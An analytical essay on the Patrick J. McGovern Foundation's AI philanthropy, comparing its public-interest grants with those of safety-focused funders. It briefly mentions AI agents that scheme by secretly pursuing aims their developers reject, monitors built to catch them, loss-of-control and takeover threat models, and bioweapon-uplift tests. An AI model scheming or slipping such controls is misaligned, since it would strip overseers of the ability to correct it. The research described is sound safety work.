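The foundation's grant most clearly connected with the Paris summit of February 2025 was $1 million, given in 2024 to a "Trust & Safety Tooling Hub" that would supply open-source safety tools to companies of all sizes. The hub was very probably ROOST, a project with the same purpose that launched around the summit. Small companies often can't afford to build their own systems for finding child abuse images or other harmful material, and free software would spare them much of the cost. The foundation's 2025 grant list includes no further grant to the hub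 or to ROOST.

Current AI, a partnership to support AI in the public interest, also launched around the Paris summit, but it appears on neither of the foundation's grant lists. The foundation may still have contributed, since it leaves some grants off its lists and could have given through an intermediary. It gave the Paris Peace Forum $300,000 in 2024 and $250,000 in 2025, partly for work on AI governance, but the forum is an annual event separate from the summit.

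Before the India summit of February 2026, the foundation promised to bring "insights from its portfolio" but did not name a sum of money. Dhar was due to speak on three panels, which might persuade people but would not commit the foundation to anything. Several of the foundation's grantees work in India, including Open Climate Fix, but it funded them through its ordinary grantmaking.

### Private money in public rule-making

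Guterres said at the same India summit that the future of AI could not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires", according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits* (2026). The foundation would surely agree, but it is itself a private fortune with five trustees, probably three from one family, and it pays for work at the UN office that deals with AI.

The usual worry about such gifts is that they will shift a public body's priorities, more than that they will act as bribes. A body that depends on donations tends to do the work that donors like, and may put off work that they find dull or unwelcome. Voters cannot remove a foundation that sets bad priorities, as they can a government. Officials may also become reluctant to criticise a donor. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technology, praised the foundation in the same announcement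 that listed its $1 million grant to ODET.

Overlapping roles add to the worry. Dhar helped write a report that called for a UN AI office, and the next year his foundation gave money to the office the UN created. The World Economic Forum's profile of Dhar also lists him as a member of an OECD expert group on the future of AI, and the foundation funds the OECD too. None of this is secret, and advising a body and then funding it can be a sign of commitment. The overlap would be more troubling if the foundation sold AI products to governments, but the main benefit to the foundation is more influence.

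The best reply is that these bodies would otherwise lack resources. Refusing the foundation's $1 million would not have led a government to provide the money instead, and a regulator without expert staff may have to rely on what AI companies tell it. A donor with no AI business looks like a fairly safe source of help by comparison. This argument is stronger for training and research than for drafting rules, because a donor's views can end up in a policy framework it funds, whereas officials who are taught to test an AI system remain free to reach their own conclusions.

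The proposed global fund for AI would raise the question of donor influence on a larger scale. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes a 2025 plan for an initial $1–3 billion, built around voluntary gifts from governments and philanthropies. Pooling the money would limit any one donor's influence. Even if the McGovern Foundation gave the fund everything it spends in a year, that would be about 2.5% of the $3 billion that Guterres now wants. But under the 2025 plan, donors would sit on the committee that guides the fund's decisions, alongside representatives of the countries it is meant to help, so their influence would depend more on how the UN divides those seats than on how much any one of them gives.

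## How does its approach differ from that of safety-focused funders?

Safety-focused funders' main aim in AI is to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced systems. This could come from misuse, such as a terrorist using a chatbot to help make a virus, or from loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system. These funders mostly pay for research into how dangerous the systems are and how to control them, while the McGovern Foundation mostly pays for useful applications of AI and for giving more people a say in the rules. The foundation has also funded some safety work, but only 1–2% of its 2025 grant money went to safety or anything close to it.

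### Dhar's view of AI risk

Dhar responded to the argument about extinction in a 2025 radio interview, WNYC's *The U.N. Talks Artificial Intelligence*. The host played a clip of Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares argued that a future in which people are happy, healthy and free is a narrow target, and that an AI smarter than any human would probably miss it because nobody knows how to aim one. Dhar called this "a real and potential threat" that society should spend time understanding. He could imagine AI getting out of control if people made the wrong choices, but he offered his own slogan, "if we govern it, we thrive."

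This reply does not answer Soares's main point. Soares thinks nobody can steer such a system, whoever is in charge of it, and Dhar mostly talked about who is in charge. A democratic government that consulted everybody could still build a machine it couldn't control. Governance would answer the argument if it included the power to stop companies from building the machine, but Dhar did not propose that. He wanted red lines to keep AI from controlling lethal weapons on its own and from deciding matters of people's welfare without human involvement. Those rules limit what people may use AI for, and a company could obey both while building a system as capable as it liked.

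Dhar puts the harms of existing systems first. He told WNYC that they deserve the same emotion people bring to superintelligence. In an August 2023 essay for the Rockefeller Foundation, he feared that AI would entrench old inequalities and that those who already had power over it would monopolise it. He told Jeelani that markets focused on short-term profit would mostly use AI to replace workers. In *The U.N.'s AI Turning Point* (2025), an essay for *TIME*, he wrote that the familiar scary stories, including one about a machine that outgrows its makers, each carry "a fragment of truth" but together hide what AI is already doing. His examples were hopeful, such as software that spots wildfires from camera feeds and a model that finds households at risk of malnutrition. The model comes from Khushi Baby, an Indian nonprofit, and he did not mention that his foundation funds it.

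Dhar prefers to talk about governance rather than a race for the same reason. He cares less about who builds the best system first than about who decides how everyone then uses it. He thinks social media showed the danger of delaying governance, because the damage was done by the time it was clear. He told Robertson (2024), in *5 questions for Vilas Dhar*, that governments should not only regulate companies but also pay for their own positive vision of AI, as the US once did with its space programme. He has also complained that the biggest companies use most of AI's power and water to build ever stronger models, when existing ones could already solve many real problems. People who fear extinction from AI would also like less racing, though for a different reason.

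Dhar has said fairly little about catastrophe, though not out of hostility. He says he has learned from the "so-called AI doomers" as well as debated them. In his 2023 essay, he recommended rebuilding governance for the 21st century "instead of trying to predict every way that AI might generate new existential risks". In All Tech Is Human's *Vilas Dhar profile interview*, he said the most pressing issue was whether social and political institutions are ready to keep up with existing technology.

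### What safety-focused funders pay for

Two of the best-known safety-focused funders are Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Coefficient advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

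Safety-focused funders reason that if AI has even a modest chance of causing human extinction, lowering that chance could be worth more than almost any other use of their money. Some people in the field think the chance is much higher. One contributor to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* expected AI to surpass people at everything in about five years unless something changes, and thought that human extinction or complete disempowerment could be more likely than not. This might happen suddenly, through a rogue system, or gradually. Others ask for less than an overriding priority. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* quotes a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of prominent people in 2023, that ranks extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

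Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2024) describes a $709,567 grant for up to ten mentors and scholars to continue their research. MATS trains newcomers in alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside them) and governance. Open Philanthropy also gave $345,000 to AI Impacts for a survey of experts on AI progress. The typical McGovern grant is similar in size, but it might pay for a farm advice service or a newsroom tool.

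The funders also choose grantees differently. The McGovern Foundation works by invitation, whereas organisations apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A panel of recommenders then estimates how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant, software turns those estimates into proposed grants, and the donor makes the final decision. The 2024 round had a main panel and two others, named Freedom and Fairness. According to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the Fairness panel recommended $419,000 for the AI Objectives Institute, while the main and Freedom panels recommended nothing. A further $119,000, based on an average of the recommenders' views, brought the total to $538,000. The fund publishes these disagreements, but the McGovern Foundation publishes nothing comparable.

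The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed about $34 million in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, a largely machine-written reference site, so the figure is rough. That would be a little over half of the $63.4 million in grants that the McGovern Foundation listed for the year. Coefficient's overall budget would not be a good measure of its AI spending, because it also funds causes such as farm animal welfare and economic policy in India.

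### The AI Safety Fund and other overlaps

The McGovern Foundation usually leaves AI safety research to other funders, but in October 2023 it helped to start a fund for it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million. The forum's launch notice, *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, lists the foundation as a founding donor alongside those four companies, the Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. The foundation's *Foundation awards $66.4 million to advance AI and data solutions* (2023) gives its share as $1 million, at most a tenth of the total.

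Some of the money paid for tests of whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. *Latest from the FMF*, the forum's June 2025 update, describes a test from the nonprofit SecureBio with 322 questions on practical problems in virus research, many with original photographs. Textbooks rarely cover such problems, so a model that can solve them might give an amateur the help that a trained virologist would. The company Nemesys Insights wrote roughly 1,000 prompts for a similar test on bacteria.

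The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 more projects worth over $5 million in total, which the fund chose from more than 100 proposals. Apollo Research, for example, is building monitors to catch scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues aims that its developers do not want. The monitors are "black box", meaning they use only the agent's visible behavior, not its inner workings.

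The fund is now less independent. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran it at first, but the forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The AI companies' own industry body therefore manages a fund that pays for tests of their models. The change probably had little effect on the 11 new grants, since the calls for proposals had already gone out in late 2024. According to the forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Our Grants*, a database of its awards, lists no second gift to the fund.

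Two grants on the 2025 list come fairly close to safety work. The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, received $400,000 to evaluate and reduce the risks of large language models. It has received the same amount each year since 2023, when the grant was for work on open-source AI. Thorn also received $400,000, for its guardrails against AI-generated images of child abuse, bringing its total since 2023 to about $1.1 million. A safety-focused funder would probably consider the institute's work part of its cause, but not Thorn's, which addresses a terrible harm that is already happening and is not a catastrophe in the sense these funders mean. The Munich Security Conference also received $250,000 to look ahead at global security risks from AI.

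None of the foundation's 149 grants in 2025 funded technical alignment research. The foundation does fund AI testing, but usually for accuracy in everyday use. In 2026, it gave the British charity Full Fact $400,000 for a benchmark of how reliably language models describe current events. A high score on that benchmark would not rule out the possibility that a model deceives its developers.

Other foundations with broad public aims have kept funding a small amount of safety work. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $450,000 over 2025 and 2026 for meetings where leading scientists from different countries discuss how to reduce AI's risks. The Ford Foundation's *Institute for Advanced Study* (2023) lists $200,000 for a working group on both near- and long-term harms.

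### Other public-interest donors

Most large donors to AI for public benefit resemble the McGovern Foundation more than they resemble Tallinn, and some now have far more to spend.

| Donor | Commitment | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation | At least $1 billion over two years from 2026 | AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers |
| Humanity AI | $500 million, announced in 2025 | Democracy, workers, journalism, education and culture |
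| McGovern Foundation | $63.4 million in listed grants for 2025 | Applications, literacy and governance |
| OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund | $50 million for 2026 | US community groups, arts organisations and local media |

In February 2026 Dhar told Jeelani that he thought his foundation was the world's largest investor in AI for good. That became hard to maintain in September, when the Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion for AI to improve global health (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*). The pledge averages about $500 million a year, nearly eight times the McGovern Foundation's listed grants. The McGovern Foundation may still be among the largest donors that concentrate on AI.

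Humanity AI is a joint effort by several foundations, including Mellon, Ford and MacArthur. The McGovern Foundation does not appear to belong to it, and the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) does not mention McGovern. Humanity AI's first grants included $500,000 each for the Center for Democracy & Technology and a Council on Foreign Relations programme, and the McGovern Foundation also funds both organisations. A grantee that loses one of these funders might therefore turn to the other.

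The People-First AI Fund differs more in method. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026), US nonprofits with budgets between $500,000 and $10 million could apply, even if they had never used AI, and most recipients may spend the money as they choose. The McGovern Foundation is less open to applicants. But the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, one of the leading AI companies, and grantees might hesitate to criticise the company, even though the fund does not require anyone to use its products.

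The McGovern Foundation has less of that problem. Its money comes mainly from its endowment, and its announcements mention no gifts from AI companies. The closest thing to such a gift is the money that came with the Cloudera merger. The foundation does cooperate with industry, as in the AI Safety Fund, and in 2023 Dhar wrote that it worked "very closely with several companies" on principles for responsible AI.

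### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Critics of the safety-focused funders say that speculation about catastrophe draws money and attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in Noema, warns that the idea of a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators and researchers from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. It also argues that any path to extinction would pass several checkpoints, so society could see when the danger had become more pressing and change its priorities then. In the meantime, the essay argues, work on present problems would reduce some of the long-term risk.

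The complaint about money looks weak. Humanity AI's commitment alone is more than ten times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund reportedly gave in 2025, and Tallinn would probably not have spent that money on surveillance or welfare software otherwise. Much of the Gates money will go toward building tools, though, which is different from protecting people against bad ones. The complaint about attention is stronger, because a legislature can pass only a limited number of AI laws in a year, but any loss of attention is much harder to measure.

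The argument about checkpoints is out of date, because the essay describes AI systems that are easily fooled and sometimes fail at basic reasoning about causes, which is no longer a good description of the best ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that models are becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities. Checkpoints also help only if somebody notices them and acts in time. UN News (2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments want solid data before they regulate, but the technology may have moved on by the time they have it.

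People who prioritize preventing catastrophe would add that better public institutions alone cannot make an AI system controllable. A regulator can order a company to keep its AI under control, but the company cannot comply if nobody knows how. Learning how requires technical research, and the McGovern Foundation funds almost none of it.

One reply is that nobody knows how likely the catastrophe is. Axios points out that there is no scientific way to work out the odds, and that people who quote a probability of "doom" don't agree on what counts as doom. This is a good reason to distrust precise estimates but a poor reason to spend nothing, since people insure against many disasters whose odds they can't calculate.

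Nielsen (2025), who takes the danger seriously, gives a better reply in *ASI existential risk*. He argues that the basic problem is the power that superintelligence would provide, including easier ways to create dangerous technologies, whether or not the system goes rogue. He also thinks that much alignment research speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If he is right, even a perfectly obedient system could be used to cause a disaster. Technical research alone would not be enough, and governments would have to decide who may have such power and be able to enforce the decision.

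The best argument that governance capacity serves both aims rests on a proposal in PassBlue's opinion essay *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) for a small permanent UN unit to evaluate the most advanced models. AI companies would extend their existing voluntary agreements in London and Washington to the unit. It could check whether a model gives dangerous medical advice in Swahili and whether it helps people to grow viruses. The two checks would need different specialists but the same access to models and the same legal and computing staff.

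Most of the foundation's governance grants are further from this. A guide for judges will not help anyone catch a scheming agent, and a virology test will not help someone whose benefits a computer has stopped. Public bodies that can test frontier models and have the authority to act on the results would serve both aims. Giving such bodies as much as the foundation gave the AI Safety Fund in 2023 would take about 1.6% of a year's listed grants.
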